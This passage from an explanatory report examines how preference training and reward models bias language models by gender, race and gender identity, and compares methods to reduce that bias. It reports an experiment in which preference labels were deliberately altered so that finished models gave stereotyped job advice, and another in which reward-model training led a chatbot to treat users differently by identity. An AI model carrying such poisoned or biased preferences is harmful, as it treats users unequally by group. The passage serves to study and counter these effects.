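Here π is the probability of text y after prompt x in the trained model, and π_ref is its probability in the model before this step. The researchers took 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences, such as a claim that a group is unfit for professional work. Each pair made the same claim about a gender-diverse group and about men, women or another binary group. The table shows how often the sentence about the gender-diverse group had the higher reward.

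| Base model | Trained on pairs only | Trained on example replies, then pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama 7B | 83.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 13B | 74.4% | 91.5% |

Training usually raised the probability of a stigmatising claim more when it was about a gender-diverse group. A simple penalty on words like "transgender" would have had the opposite effect, pushing these figures below 50%. The result may be partly due to the prompt, which was a question about which of the two groups was "more likely". A model that has become better at answering questions might pick the familiar stereotype without endorsing it.

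The preference data contained little about these groups. A search for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" found 1,043 examples in the Reddit data, 250 in Helpful and Harmless and 12 in the third dataset. The four base models were trained on the same data in the same way, but their figures after training on pairs alone ranged from 58% to 83%. This is further evidence that both the data and the base model matter, and unlike the evidence from words for agency and communion, it concerns social groups.

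Biased preference labels can bias a finished model. In a controlled experiment in *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They changed some preference labels to favour the job that fitted the person's gender, trained reward models on these labels, and fine-tuned language models on the replies that scored highest. With ordinary reward models, the more labels they changed, the more often the finished model gave stereotypical advice. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training.

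Gaebler and colleagues largely prevented this with a different kind of reward model, which adds up weighted scores for written criteria. One criterion measures whether a reply treats people differently because of their gender, but none records which gender benefits, so the model had no direct way to learn a preference for stereotypical advice. The same design might limit a penalty on group names if no criterion acts as a substitute for the name. But the researchers added the bias themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it ordinary preference data contain.

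Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, without adding any bias. They put the identity in the user's prompt, where it is more likely to appear when people use a chatbot. For requests in which race or gender should make no difference, they scored the same reply under two prompts that were identical except for swapping "black" with "white" or "female" with "male".

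| | White minus black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Higher score under the white or male prompt | 69% | 74% |
| Difference for replies written to the white or male prompt | +0.33 | +0.38 |
| Difference for replies written to the black or female prompt | +0.15 | +0.09 |

On average, a reply scored 0.24 higher if the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Surprisingly, this has no effect on the chatbot under the training method in the study, GRPO. That method samples 16 replies to one prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others:

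$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{standard deviation of the 16 scores}}$$

If every reply to the male prompt gains 0.24, the average gains 0.24 too, and every z stays the same.

The last two rows of the table show a second effect that doesn't cancel. Scoring under the male prompt raised the scores of replies written to that prompt by 0.38, but raised those of replies written to the female prompt by only 0.09. Half the difference, about 0.15, is a bonus that a reply gets under the prompt it was written for. For race, the bonus is 0.09. Among replies to the female prompt, those that better match what the reward model has learned to associate with women will score above the rest. Training can therefore teach the chatbot to answer men and women differently even when the question doesn't call for it.

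Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model only on text without references to people, and it treated the groups almost alike. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training with the reward model, it was more helpful but also more biased. Its answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan, depended more on race and gender. Its open-ended answers contained more stereotypes and more unrequested comments about the person's identity. These measures show how much the answers differed, but not whether one group consistently got worse ones.

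The team tried four ways to prevent this. One averages a reply's scores under both prompts, but a reply with scores of 10 and 2 beats one with two scores of 5, so this method can fail to penalize a large difference between the prompts. The most successful method takes the replies written for men, changes the gendered words, and scores them under the female prompt alongside the replies written for women. It does the same in the other direction, and adjusts the training rewards to bring the average scores of the two sets together. This kept most of the gain in helpfulness and produced the best open-ended answers. All four methods slowed the growth of the bias, but none kept the chatbot as even-handed as it had been before training with the reward model.
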